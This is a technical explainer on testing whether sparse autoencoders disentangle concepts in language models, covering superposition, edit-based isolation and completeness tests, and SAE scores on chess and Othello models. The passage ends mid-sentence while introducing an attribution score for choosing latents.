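# Testing whether sparse autoencoders separate concepts: attribute swaps, spurious-correlation removal and distinct latent sets

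## What it means for a representation to separate concepts

A sparse autoencoder is a neural network that researchers train on the internal state of another network, usually a language model, to break that state into parts a person can name. It is a tool of interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs. The method appeals to researchers largely because they hope that one part will stand for gender, for example, and another for profession, so that they can turn one down without changing the other. Training does not guarantee this separation, so several groups have built tests for it. These tests rely on shared ideas about how networks store concepts and what it means to store them separately.

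### Concepts as directions

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers for each token, called the activation. In Meta's Llama2-7B, this vector has 4,096 entries. A concept is any property a person can name and label, such as gender, profession or the colour red.

In the simplest arrangement, each concept would have its own neuron, which is roughly one entry of the vector. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes neurons in image classifiers that do match a single visual property. Such neurons seem rare in large language models, where many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. A polysemantic neuron's activation therefore gives a researcher little information about which concept is present, and editing it affects several concepts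 at once.

The alternative is to look for concepts in directions. On this picture an activation is a weighted sum,

$$x = a_1 W_1 + a_2 W_2 + a_3 W_3 + \dots$$

where each $W_i$ is the direction that belongs to one concept and $a_i$ is the strength with which that concept is present. The best-known evidence comes from word vectors: subtract the vector for "man" from that for "king", add "woman", and the result lies near "queen".

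Representing concepts as directions also lets a network store more concepts than it has dimensions, which Elhage and colleagues call superposition. A space of $n$ dimensions holds only $n$ perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $n$. They demonstrated superposition in a tiny network that had to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs whose members pointed in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon. Directions that are not quite perpendicular overlap, so one active feature looks like faint activity in others, which is called interference. Rare features are seldom active at the same time, so the benefit of storing more of them outweighs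 the interference.

How far this carries over to large models remains uncertain. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still presents superposition as a hypothesis. It also notes that many directions found since come much closer than neurons to representing a single concept, and that some of them causally influence what a model does.

### The sparse autoencoder

If activations are sums of many overlapping directions with only a few in use at once, then recovering the directions is a problem of sparse coding, and the sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a cheap way to attempt it. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a suite of eight evaluations for these networks, give the basic form:

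$$h = \text{ReLU}(W_E\, x + b_E)$$
$$\hat{x} = W_D\, h + b_D$$
$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|h\|_1$$

The first line is the encoder. It multiplies the activation $x$ by a matrix, adds a constant vector and replaces every negative result with zero (the ReLU function). Each entry of $h$ is the activation value of one latent. There are more latents than entries in $x$, and Karvonen and colleagues trained versions with roughly 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents. The second line is the decoder, which reconstructs the activation as $\hat{x}$. Each latent has a direction, which is one column of $W_D$. The decoder multiplies each active latent's direction by the latent's value, sums the results and adds a constant vector.

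Training adjusts all the weights to lower the loss $\mathcal{L}$. The first term of the loss is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalizes the sum of the latents' values, which pushes most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of this penalty. A popular variant, the TopK SAE, drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest values. For either type, researchers measure sparsity by L0, the average number of latents active on an input, with a lower L0 meaning a sparser code. Karvonen and colleagues advise comparing SAEs at L0 values between 20 and 200.

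New SAE designs are usually judged by how well they reconstruct activations at low L0, but good reconstruction does not show that latents match concepts. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an SAE with unlimited latents and an L0 of 1 could in theory reconstruct every activation perfectly without being interpretable. It could reserve one latent for each activation, like a lookup table. Neither term of the loss refers to concepts, so any match between latents and concepts is a by-product of sparsity and has to be tested.

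### Three requirements

Take a latent set, a group of latents that a researcher has chosen to stand for one concept. Editing it means overwriting the values $h_i$ of those latents with new values $h_i'$ and decoding again. If the researcher also keeps whatever part of the activation the SAE failed to rebuild, the edited activation is

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \sum_{i \in S} (h_i' - h_i)\, d_i$$

where $S$ is the latent set and $d_i$ is the direction of latent $i$. The edit moves the activation along the directions of the chosen latents and nowhere else. Whatever those directions contain, the edit changes.

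A representation is disentangled if one concept can change without the others. For a set of latents, this requires that editing the set changes the target concept, that the edit leaves other concepts unchanged (isolation), and that the set carries the whole concept, with none of it in other latents (completeness). *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests the first two requirements by replacing part of the model's activation for one city with the corresponding part for another, then checking that, for example, the model's answer about the continent changes while its answer about the language does not.

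A set of latents is complete if it contains all the latents for a concept. Karvonen and colleagues observe that steering a few influential latents can change a model's behaviour even when the concept is spread over many more, so successful steering is little evidence of completeness. They instead set the chosen latents to zero (zero-ablation) and check whether any of the concept remains, a test that only a complete set will pass.

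To see what remains, they use a linear probe, a classifier trained on labelled examples to detect a concept from activations. It computes a weighted sum of the activation entries and classifies the concept as present if the sum is above a threshold. Probes can also show why separation matters in practice. Suppose a probe is trained to classify professions on data in which most of the nurses are women and most of the professors are men. The probe may learn to rely on gender, which is a spurious correlation because it helps predict profession in those data but is irrelevant to the task. A latent set for gender that met all three requirements would let a researcher remove that reliance and keep the rest of the classifier's skill.

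No method can fully isolate two concepts when one entails the other. For example, changing a city's country to one on another continent must also change the city's continent. Huang and colleagues add that a model may store two attributes in a form that no method can separate. A low isolation score would then reflect how the model stores them, and an SAE that scored higher would be misdescribing the model.

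### A latent for red round things

A small invented example shows that a representation can meet some of these requirements and fail others. In it, a network processes 100 objects, of which 45 are red and round, 5 are red and square, 5 are blue and round, and 45 are blue and square. Each activation is exactly the sum of a direction for the object's color and a direction for its shape, so a red round object produces the "red" direction plus the "round" direction.

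Now suppose that one latent of an SAE fires only on red round objects. Guessing "red" when it fires and "blue" when it is silent gives the right colour for 95 of the 100 objects. The score is this high because colour and shape are linked in this collection. If the shapes were evenly divided among the colours, the same rule would be right for 75.

This latent is useless for editing colour alone, because its direction is red plus round, the combination it has to reconstruct. Setting it to zero on a red round object removes both the colour and the shape. Switching it on for a blue square adds both redness and roundness to the activation. The latent never fires on the five red squares, and editing it does not change their colour.

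With a second latent for red squares, the pair detects red without error. The pair is also complete, because setting both latents to zero removes all red. Isolation still fails, because this also removes the shape of every red object. A researcher could change a round object from red to blue and keep its shape by turning "red round" off and "blue round" on, but would need to know each object's shape beforehand and choose the edit to match. With separate latents for red, blue, round and square, the same edit would work for every object, turning red off and blue on.

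Both codes use four latents and rebuild the activations perfectly, but the training loss is lower for the one with joint latents. Suppose the concept directions are perpendicular and of length 1, and every latent's direction also has length 1, as SAEs usually require. The code with separate concepts then describes a red round object with two active latents of value 1, for a penalty of 2. The code with joint latents uses one latent of value $\sqrt{2}$, for a penalty of about 1.41, and its L0 is 1 instead of 2. As the number of combinations grows, it eventually favours separate latents. Elhage and colleagues discuss a neuroscience example in which a population of neurons must represent four shapes in four colours. This would take sixteen joint units, such as a "red triangle" neuron, but only eight separate ones, so separate latents have some advantage when a dictionary is too narrow for all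 the pairs. Pairs that are common enough may still get latents of their own.

### Detection and intervention

The example fails because the latent's direction represents more than the concept it is named after, a problem wholly inside the SAE. In real models, failures can also arise downstream, because later layers may make little use of a latent's direction even when the latent accurately tracks a concept in the input.

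In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) separately measured how well latents in Google's Gemma-2 models detect concepts in the input and how well they steer the output. For each latent, they listed the words that its direction promotes. The input score is the share of the latent's most strongly activating tokens that are on this list. The output score measures how far the listed words rise in the model's predictions when the latent is amplified. One latent fired on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82 but an output score near zero. Amplifying it moderately had no visible effect, and amplifying it strongly made the model repeat the word "school". Another latent, which promoted "hair", had an input score of 0 but an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it made the model write fluent sentences about a girl's hair. Few latents scored high on both measures.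 Those with high input scores were concentrated in the early layers, and those with high output scores in the late layers.

That result concerns whether an edit reaches its target at all. The clearest evidence on side effects comes from *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which used generated sentences with known labels for voice, tense, sentiment and subject domain. Correlational measures suggested that the SAEs separated these concepts well, since most latents predicted only one concept, although a typical concept was spread over about ten latents. The researchers therefore expected that editing a concept's best latent might change the target too little but would not affect other concepts. The edits did raise the target concept, but they also shifted unrelated ones. To measure this, Mueller and colleagues divided the change in the target by the summed changes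 in all the values of the other concepts. For a standard SAE on the small model Pythia-70M, this ratio averaged 0.29, so the side effects together outweighed the intended effect by about three to one. A TopK SAE did much better, at 0.84.

The ratio overstates the spill onto any single value, because it sums over several other values. The edits also set a latent to five times its highest value in the training data, which may cause side effects that gentler edits would avoid, and the measurements come from probes on the model's last layer, not from its actual output. Even so, the correlational measures did not reveal the spill, so passing a detection test is a reason to run an intervention test as well.

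### What variational autoencoders already taught

The word "disentangled" was used in work on images before it was applied to SAEs. *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (2018) defines a disentangled representation as one in which individual units each respond to one factor behind the data, such as an object's position or lighting, and stay fairly constant when other factors change. Researchers favoured the variational autoencoder (VAE), which compresses an image into a few noisy numbers, called latents, and rebuilds the image from them. Its loss includes a penalty that pushes the latents towards independent bell curves, and the β-VAE multiplies that penalty by a constant, β. In *Early Visual Concept Learning with Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2016), a network with ten latents and β = 4 was trained on simple two-dimensional images. Five latents learned to represent the factors that had generated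 the data, and the other five went unused. With β = 0, the representation was entangled.

This was done without labels, and Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, showed that something other than the data must have been doing part of the work. Their theorem is easiest to see with two independent factors, $z_1$ for size and $z_2$ for brightness, each following the same bell curve. Define two new variables:

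$$u_1 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

These also follow independent bell curves and describe every image just as completely, but each mixes size with brightness. A method that uses only images has no basis for choosing $z$ over $u$, because both descriptions imply the same images with the same frequencies. Locatello and colleagues proved that such an alternative exists for any set of two or more independent factors with a probability density, whatever its shape, and that every new variable can depend on every old one. So no method is guaranteed to find the right factors without supervision or built-in assumptions about both the model and the data.

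They supported this by training more than 12,000 models, covering six methods and seven image data sets. The random seed and the training settings mattered more than the choice of method, and good models seemed impossible to identify without labels. The gap between detection and intervention also appears in VAE research. Leeb, Bauer and colleagues (2021) warned in *Exploring the Latent Space of Autoencoders with Interventional Assays* that a latent can correlate with a factor yet have no causal effect on it when the network generates new images.

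None of this proves that SAEs must fail, because the theorem covers methods that assume nothing in particular about how the data arose. Locatello and colleagues say that methods with suitable assumptions may succeed on real data. They note that linear independent component analysis can recover independent sources that mix linearly and do not follow bell curves. An SAE assumes that concepts add up linearly and that few are active at once. The second assumption lets a sparsity penalty distinguish the original description from the rotated one above. If only size is active, the original is (1, 0) and the rotated one is (0.71, 0.71), which has twice as many active entries. The theorem also assumes that the factors are independent, which concepts in ordinary text often are not. Locatello and colleagues expected a similar result for dependent factors but did not prove one.

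The outcome still depends on the assumptions, and sparsity assumes that each input can be represented with few active latents. For the red and round objects, this assumption selects the dictionary that tangles the two concepts. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) makes the general point that correlated or hierarchical concepts can support substantively different dictionaries, and that a low reconstruction error does not establish which one is right.

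SAEs trained on the same model also don't reliably learn the same latents. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) trained TopK SAEs repeatedly on Pythia-160M, changing only the random seed. After they paired the most similar latents from two runs, the directions matched fairly well, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.81 (1 means identical). But on a given input, only about 40% of the latents active in either run were active in both. They also proved that two runs must nearly match if reconstruction is accurate, latents that fire together have sufficiently distinct directions, and the combinations in which latents fire are varied enough, which requires that no two latents always fire together.

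Agreement of this kind between runs is a weaker property than separation, and Nelson and colleagues call it a "bare minimum". If two runs both learned a latent for red round things, they would agree perfectly, but neither would let a researcher change the colour without changing the shape. Testing for separation requires inputs whose concepts are already known, and there is no agreed list of the concepts an ordinary language model holds.

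## Chess and Othello models, where the right features are known

For board games, the right features are known. Replaying the record of a chess game shows exactly what stands on each of the 64 squares after every move, so a short program can label millions of positions without error. *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) proposed training language models on chess because the game is simple and deterministic, and its exact state is known at every step. Researchers later tested SAEs on two such models, one for Othello and one for chess.

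### Two models that never see a board

In Othello, two players, one black and one white, take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the mover's colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. Four discs occupy the centre at the start, which leaves 60 squares to play on.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small GPT-style model, OthelloGPT, to predict the next move in a game of Othello, given only the earlier moves. The model had 8 layers, activations of 512 entries and a vocabulary of 60 words, one for each playable square. They trained it on 20 million games generated by choosing legal moves at random, so it had rules to learn but no strategy. After training, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared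 with 93% before training. Memorized games cannot explain this, because the error rate on unseen games was still only 0.02% when Li and colleagues removed one of the four possible opening moves from the training data, and with it a quarter of all possible games.

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, built a chess counterpart with the same number of layers and width, and a deeper 16-layer version. These models read game records one character at a time in standard notation, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", where "Nf3" moves a knight to f3. Karvonen trained them on 16 million human games from the website Lichess. More than 99% of the moves they produce are legal. In a sample of 100 of their games, every game had reached a sequence of moves not found in the training data by the tenth turn.

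### Editing the board inside the model

The legal moves depend on where the pieces stand, so both models probably keep track of the board. Li and colleagues tested this in OthelloGPT by training probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the model's activations. Linear probes got more than 20% of the squares wrong at every layer. Nonlinear probes, which have an extra layer, got only 1.7% wrong at OthelloGPT's best layer, compared with about 26% on an untrained copy of the model. The team concluded that OthelloGPT represents the board, but not as simple directions.

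They also edited the activations to test whether the model uses what the probes detect. They took a partial game and chose one square to change, for example turning a white disc on e6 black. They then nudged the activation, step by step, in the direction that most raised the probe's score for "e6 is black". Editing one layer was not enough, because later layers also draw on unedited information from earlier in the game, which partly undid the change. They therefore repeated the edit at every layer from a chosen one onwards.

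To measure success, they compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. If that board had $N$ legal moves, they took the model's top $N$ predictions and counted the illegal moves among them plus the legal moves missing from them. Over 1,000 cases, this error count averaged 2.68 without the edit and 0.12 with it. Each mistake counts twice, once for the illegal move and once for the legal move it displaced, so at most 6 cases in 100 contained any mistake. The edit worked just as well on 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, where the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

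The list of legal moves assumes that only one square of the board has changed, so the count also partly tests whether the edit left the other 63 unchanged. An edit that disturbed many of them would often have changed which moves the model predicts as legal, and so raised the count. The count would not detect a disturbed square that affects no legal move.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the board is linear after all, provided the labels are right. OthelloGPT does not store whether a disc is black or white. It stores whether the disc belongs to the player about to move. To see why this defeats a linear probe for colour, write $c = +1$ for a black disc and $c = -1$ for a white one, and write $s = +1$ when Black is to move and $s = -1$ when White is. The model stores the product

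$$m = s \cdot c$$

which is $+1$ for "mine" and $-1$ for "yours". Recovering the colour means multiplying $m$ by $s$ again, and no weighted sum of activation entries can multiply two stored quantities. A linear probe for colour can therefore tell empty squares from occupied ones but can only guess between black and white. About 53% of squares are empty on average, so such a probe should be right on about 53% plus half of the remaining 47%, or 76%. Nanda and colleagues measured 75%. When they relabelled the squares as mine, yours or empty, the accuracy of linear probes rose to 99.6%.

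With linear directions, editing becomes a single addition at each layer:

$$x' = x + \alpha\, p$$

where $p$ is the probe's direction for the new content of the square and $\alpha$ sets the strength. This has the same form as an edit to SAE latents, except that the direction comes from labelled examples instead of from a decoder. It worked slightly better than the nonlinear method. Changing the owner of a disc cut the average error count from 2.72 to 0.10, and erasing a disc cut it from 2.73 to 0.02. Nanda and colleagues had thus shown that OthelloGPT holds a usable direction for each square, and that moving along it changes little else that matters for legal play.

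The evidence from chess is similar but weaker. Karvonen trained linear probes to classify each square as empty or as holding one of the twelve kinds of piece, and the best probes on the 8-layer model were 99.1% accurate. He then chose a piece that the model was about to move, such as a pawn on c2, and subtracted the direction for "my pawn on c2" from the model's activations, leaving the game record unchanged. He sampled five moves and checked whether they were legal on a board without that piece. The unedited model typically moved the deleted piece, so only 41.0% of its moves were legal over 5,000 positions. With the edit, 90.4% were legal.

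Karvonen also mapped what the probes detected before and after one such edit. The pawn on c2 disappeared from the map, but the other pawns became fainter too, which is a small failure of isolation. The share of legal moves is a poor test for this kind of damage, because a slightly faded pawn on g2 makes a sampled move illegal only if the move depends on that pawn.

### Coverage and board reconstruction

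All of these edits used probes, which need labels. An SAE has to find its directions without labels, but we can use the known board states to check how well it does. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) trained more than 500 SAEs on each of the two 8-layer models, using activations from after the sixth layer, and compared their latents with a catalogue of board state properties. These are yes-or-no facts about a position, such as "there is a knight on f3". For chess, the basic catalogue has 768 properties, one for each of twelve kinds of piece on each of 64 squares. For Othello, it has 128, one for each of two kinds of disc on each of 64 squares.

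A latent has a continuous value and a property is either true or false, so the comparison needs a cut-off. Latent $i$ counts as "on" if its value exceeds a fraction $t$ of the highest value it reaches in the data. Written as a formula,

$$\phi_{i,t}(x) = 1 \ \text{ if } \ h_i(x) > t \cdot h_i^{\max}, \ \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

This turns the latent into a classifier for any property $g$. Its precision is the share of the positions where it is on in which $g$ is true. Its recall is the share of the positions where $g$ is true in which it is on. The F1 score combines the two and is high only if both are high:

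$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Coverage takes the best single latent for each property and averages the results over the catalogue $G$:

$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{g \in G} \max_{i,\,t} F_1(\phi_{i,t};\, g)$$

A coverage of 1 means that every property has a latent of its own that detects it perfectly.

Board reconstruction uses all the latents together. On 1,000 games, Karvonen and colleagues gave each latent a label for every property that it detects with a precision of at least 0.95. A latent may earn several labels or none. They then took another 1,000 games and rebuilt each position from the labels of the latents that were on:

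$$P_g(x) = 1 \ \text{ if any latent labelled } g \text{ is on, and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

The score is the F1 of the rebuilt board against the true board $b(x)$, averaged over the set $D$ of test positions:

$$\text{Reconstruction} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \max_t F_1\big(P(x);\, b(x)\big)$$

The precision rule sets no minimum for recall, so a latent that is active in only a few of the positions with a knight on f3 still gets the label, as long as it is almost never active in other positions.

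### Five latents for one knight

Suppose that an SAE has five latents for a knight on f3. Each is on in a different fifth of the positions where the knight is there, and none is ever on otherwise. Each latent has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.2, so its F1 score is

$$\frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.2}{1 + 0.2} = 0.33$$

Coverage uses only the best latent, so it is 0.33 for this property. Reconstruction uses all five latents, since each qualifies for the label. One of them is active whenever the knight is there, so the rebuilt board always has the knight in the right place and the reconstruction score is 1.

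Coverage can also be nearly perfect when board reconstruction fails. A latent that is on in every position with the knight, and in a few without it, might have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.94, which gives an F1 score of 0.97. But its precision is below the 0.95 threshold, so it gets no label. Unless another latent has that label, the knight never appears on the rebuilt board.

Neither score shows whether anyone could remove the knight and nothing else. The five latents may divide the positions by some other fact, so that one of them is active only when White has both the knight and a pawn on e4. Like the latent for red round things, it responds to a combination. It has a precision of 1 for each piece, so it gets both labels and helps to reconstruct both pieces. If its direction combines the two, zeroing it removes both.

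Coverage penalizes such latents only for the cases they miss. The latent for red round objects was on for 45 of the 50 red objects and for no blue ones, so its recall for "red" was 0.9 and its F1 score was 0.95. When two concepts usually occur together, a latent for the pair gets an almost perfect score for each.

Both SAE scores therefore test detection, since neither involves an edit. The earlier experiments did edit the model's representation of the board, but along probe directions. The board-model studies use labelled concepts and edits in separate experiments, while later tests on language models edit SAE latents and then check labelled concepts.

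### What the SAEs scored

The best scores that Karvonen and colleagues obtained for pieces on squares were these:

| Score | Linear probe | SAE, trained model | SAE, randomly initialized model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, coverage | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.11 |
| Chess, reconstruction | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.01 |
| Othello, coverage | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.27 |
| Othello, reconstruction | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.08 |

The latents together capture most of the board state, especially in Othello, but individual latents match it much less well. The best latent for a typical piece on a typical square has an F1 score of about 0.5, far from what a latent representing only that piece would score. Karvonen and colleagues attribute the gap between the collective and individual scores to latents that represent configurations, such as a white pawn on e4 together with a white knight on f3.

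The probes found linear directions for nearly all the squares in the same layer, and the earlier edits had shown that OthelloGPT responds to directions of this kind. The low coverage therefore seems to come from the SAEs mostly learning other features, rather than from a lack of suitable directions in the model.

The exact figures are uncertain. For chess, a breakdown by property in the same paper lists SAE scores of 0.41 for coverage and 0.67 for reconstruction on these same squares, without explaining the difference from 0.48 and 0.85. For Othello, the coverage score may be too low. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, used the same scoring suite and noticed that it leaves out empty squares but still divides by 192 properties, although only 128 remain, so coverage cannot exceed 0.667. If the published 0.52 has the same limit, the average F1 score is about 0.78, and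 single-square latents are considerably more common in Othello than the table suggests. The probe's 0.99 is above that limit, so it must have been calculated differently.

The scores were also meant for comparing SAEs, and they showed differences that the usual measures miss. SAEs with 8,192 latents did better on coverage and reconstruction than SAEs with 4,096, but looked no better on sparsity or on how well the model still predicts moves from reconstructed activations. Scores also varied by type of SAE. Cao and colleagues compared eight types on OthelloGPT at roughly equal sparsity (184 to 260 latents active on average), and the SAEs' reconstruction scores ranged from 0.46 to 0.94.

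### Pins, forks and checks

Karvonen and colleagues made a second list for chess, covering properties that matter for legal and strategic play, such as pins and forks. In a pin, a piece cannot move without exposing the king behind it to capture. A fork is an attack on several of the opponent's important pieces at once. The table shows some of the results. Its last two columns give the scores of SAEs trained on a randomly initialized model.

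| Property | Linear probe (F1) | SAE coverage | SAE reconstruction | Coverage, random weights | Reconstruction, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player to move is in check | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Player to move has a queen | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Player to move can give check | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.03 |
| Fork | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
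| Pin | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.00 |

The SAEs score poorly on pins and forks, but so do the probes, which were trained on labels. Karvonen and colleagues infer that the chess model does not represent these properties linearly, and they leave open whether it represents them at all. An SAE can only describe what is in the activations, so its low scores here are not evidence against it. The probe serves as a skyline, a supervised score that shows roughly how high a score is achievable on the test. Without that comparison, the SAE would appear to have failed.

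A property can also be broader than any of the SAE's latents. One latent that the researchers examined by hand activates only for pins that arise when a player blocks a check along a diagonal, wherever this happens on the board and whichever piece is pinned. Such a latent has high precision for this kind of pin but low recall for pins in general.

Check is the only property in the table with perfect scores throughout. This may be partly because the notation puts a plus sign after any move that gives check, so the model only has to retain a recent character.

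### Controls for easy answers

A high score can come from something much simpler than a representation of the board, so Karvonen and colleagues built three safeguards into their tests.

The researchers defined the properties relative to the player to move, as Nanda and colleagues had done for Othello. If an SAE latent that perfectly detected "my disc on e6" were scored against "black disc on e6", it would be wrong about half of the time, and the choice of label would make it seem to mix up the colours. To avoid this, the researchers took activations only just before White moves, where "mine" and "white" mean the same thing. In chess records, these points are the full stops after the move numbers. Using full stops also avoids characters in the middle of a move, such as the "f" in "Nf3", where the true position is unclear.

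Labelling a latent by piece colour and square can make it look like a mixture of unrelated facts when it may track only one. One latent was active for a knight on e2 and for a knight on e7. The researchers suggest that it may track an opponent's knight on the e-file, one square in front of the opponent's back rank. That square is e7 when White is to move and e2 when Black is.

The second safeguard is to exclude pieces on their starting squares from the score. Many pieces stay there for some time, so a latent that tracks only how far along the text is can "detect" a white rook on a1 during the opening without any knowledge of the moves. To measure the problem, Karvonen and colleagues trained an SAE on activations from after the first layer of the chess model, where linear probes find very little information about the board. Its reconstruction score fell from 0.52 to 0.01 when these pieces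 were excluded. Excluding both these pieces and the empty squares lowered the linear probe's score only from 0.99 to 0.98.

So position in the text alone was enough to get more than half of a perfect score. Confounds like this make separation hard to test in general. Two concepts, here the stage of the game and the location of a piece, occur together so often that a latent for one can be mistaken for a latent for the other. In chess, a researcher can use the starting squares to list the affected cases and drop them, but ordinary text has no equivalent.

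For the third safeguard, the team trained SAEs on a model of the same design whose weights were still random. Such a network has learned nothing about chess, yet its activations carry traces of the input, and an SAE can pick these up. For pieces on squares, the control is reassuring, since chess reconstruction falls from 0.85 to 0.01. For some of the strategic properties it is not. SAEs on the random chess model score 0.93 and 0.95 for the presence of a queen, because queens tend to leave the board as the game goes on and the move number alone is a good guide. The trained model's 0.96 and 0.97 are therefore almost no evidence that it tracks queens. (The same kind of control on language models has had more troubling results.)

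Coverage is particularly open to this sort of inflation. A latent that is always on has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to $q$, the share of positions in which the property is true, so its F1 score is

$$\frac{2q}{1+q}$$

A latent that is always on already gets a coverage of 0.52 for a property that is true in 35% of positions. The random model's coverage for "can give check" is also 0.52, and the trained model's is barely higher, at 0.54. For pins, the trained model's coverage is 0.33 and the random model's is 0.25. The reconstruction scores for random weights are close to zero for both properties, because a latent that is always on fails the precision rule unless the property is nearly always true.

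### The limits of the answer key

Researchers choose the catalogue of properties, and a model that plays legally may represent the game in other terms. Nanda and colleagues found a linear direction in OthelloGPT for whether the latest move flipped the disc on a given square, a fact that isn't needed to describe a position. Subtracting this direction cut the error count from 1.69 to 0.49, so the model uses it. An SAE latent for "just flipped" would be a correct finding, but it would not be counted under a catalogue that lists only pieces on squares.

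In the second half of a game, OthelloGPT often gets the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the full board. A shortcut may be enough to find legal moves late in the game, when few squares are empty and most of those are legal. Edits to the model's internal representation of the board still worked in these late positions, with an average error count of 0.11, so the model appears to use both the board and the shortcuts.

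These findings make low coverage harder to interpret, because an SAE may have used its latents for facts that the catalogue omits. They do less to explain the gap between SAEs and probes on single squares, because the directions for squares are in the activations and affect the predictions, whatever else the model stores. No comparable edit exists for pins and forks, so it is much less clear that the catalogue describes what the model represents there.

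### Later work on SAEs in Othello models

Since 2025, several groups have applied SAEs to Othello models again. *How GPT learns layer by layer* (2025) claims that SAEs give a more disentangled picture of OthelloGPT's compositional features than linear probes do. This need not contradict the table above, in which probes score much higher. A probe is trained to find a particular property, so it scores well on a catalogue of known properties but cannot discover unlisted ones. Neither coverage nor reconstruction can establish whether the SAE's latents are disentangled in the sense that they can be edited separately.

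Zhang (2026), in *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, took each latent and looked for a rule that predicts when it is on, whereas coverage starts from a property and looks for a latent. Each rule was a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the game. The model was smaller, with 128-entry activations, and played on a 6-by-6 board. In the first layer, 35.8% of the SAE's latents had a rule with an F1 score above 0.99. The share fell with depth, to 6.8% in the last layer.

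Poor training probably did not cause the shortfall, since the model predicted legal moves almost as accurately from the reconstructed activations as from the original ones. The shortfall is partly due to the trees being able to test only the facts on a hand-written list. Zhang estimates that between 13% and 20% of the learned units respond to something that this list does not capture well.

A latent can also match a good rule and still mix several concepts. A tree can join several facts, so a latent that is on only when one square is mine, a second is yours and a third is empty may have an F1 score of 1. A person can easily interpret such a latent but can't use it to change just one of the three squares. Zhang's result shows that many latents in the early layers can be described exactly, which is a weaker property than each representing a single concept.

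Zhang then edited individual units in six experiments, two of which changed SAE latents, one for the history of moves and one for the state of the board. Earlier work had instead edited along probe directions. Zhang designed the experiments to confirm that the units drive the model's predictions, which is the first of the three requirements for separation. Testing isolation also requires checking that every other square stays the same, and a board game is unusually well suited to that check.

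Cao and colleagues studied rules rather than positions. They sorted illegal Othello moves into those onto an occupied square, those that trap no disc, and those that would be legal only for the other player. Linear probes trained with labels separated legal from illegal moves with an AUROC of 0.94. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen illegal move scores higher than a randomly chosen legal one, so guessing gives 0.5.

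They then tried to detect violations without labels. After each move, they measured how far the activation had travelled since the previous one:

$$d_t = \|x_t - x_{t-1}\|$$

They compared this distance with its usual value at the same point in legal games, and looked for moves after which the steps became shorter. The method reached an AUROC of 0.68 on the activations themselves. It did better on the values of an SAE's latents for several of the eight types, the best of which reached 0.75.

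The SAE's code therefore makes rule violations somewhat easier to spot, though much less so than labels do. This doesn't show that any latent stands for "illegal move", because the distance adds up changes across all 8,192 latents and the improvement could come from small shifts in hundreds of them. Cao and colleagues did not edit any latents, and they leave for later work the question of whether pushing the activations towards a violation would make the model treat a move as illegal.

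## Choosing the latents for a concept and editing them

To test whether an SAE for a language model separates concepts, a researcher first has to pick the few latents that are supposed to stand for a concept, such as gender or a city's country, and then change their values. The SAE may have 65,000 unlabeled latents, whereas in a board game the researcher can check every latent against a list of known facts. The same SAE can appear to separate concepts well or badly depending on how the researcher picks the latents and changes their values.

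### A sparse probe on the latents

The simplest way to choose latents for a concept is to train a classifier that predicts the concept from the latents' values, then keep the latents it relies on. Huang and colleagues did this in RAVEL, using an SAE with 16,384 latents trained on activations from Llama2-7B. They trained the classifier with a penalty on its weights, like the sparsity penalty in an SAE's loss, and kept every latent whose weight exceeded a small threshold. A stronger penalty gives a smaller set of latents, and the best strength differed between attributes.

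This method chooses latents that predict the concept, which need not be the latents that the model uses. The classifier's input doesn't include the directions that the latents add to the activation, so it could well choose a latent like the one for "primary", which tracked its word accurately but had almost no effect on the output. The penalty can also leave the set incomplete. If two latents always fire together, the solution with the smallest penalty puts all the weight on the one with the larger values. The other latent is then left out of the set, although it carries the concept just as reliably.

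### The attribution score

A second route takes the latents' directions into account. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, first train a linear probe for the concept on the model's activations. They then give each latent the score

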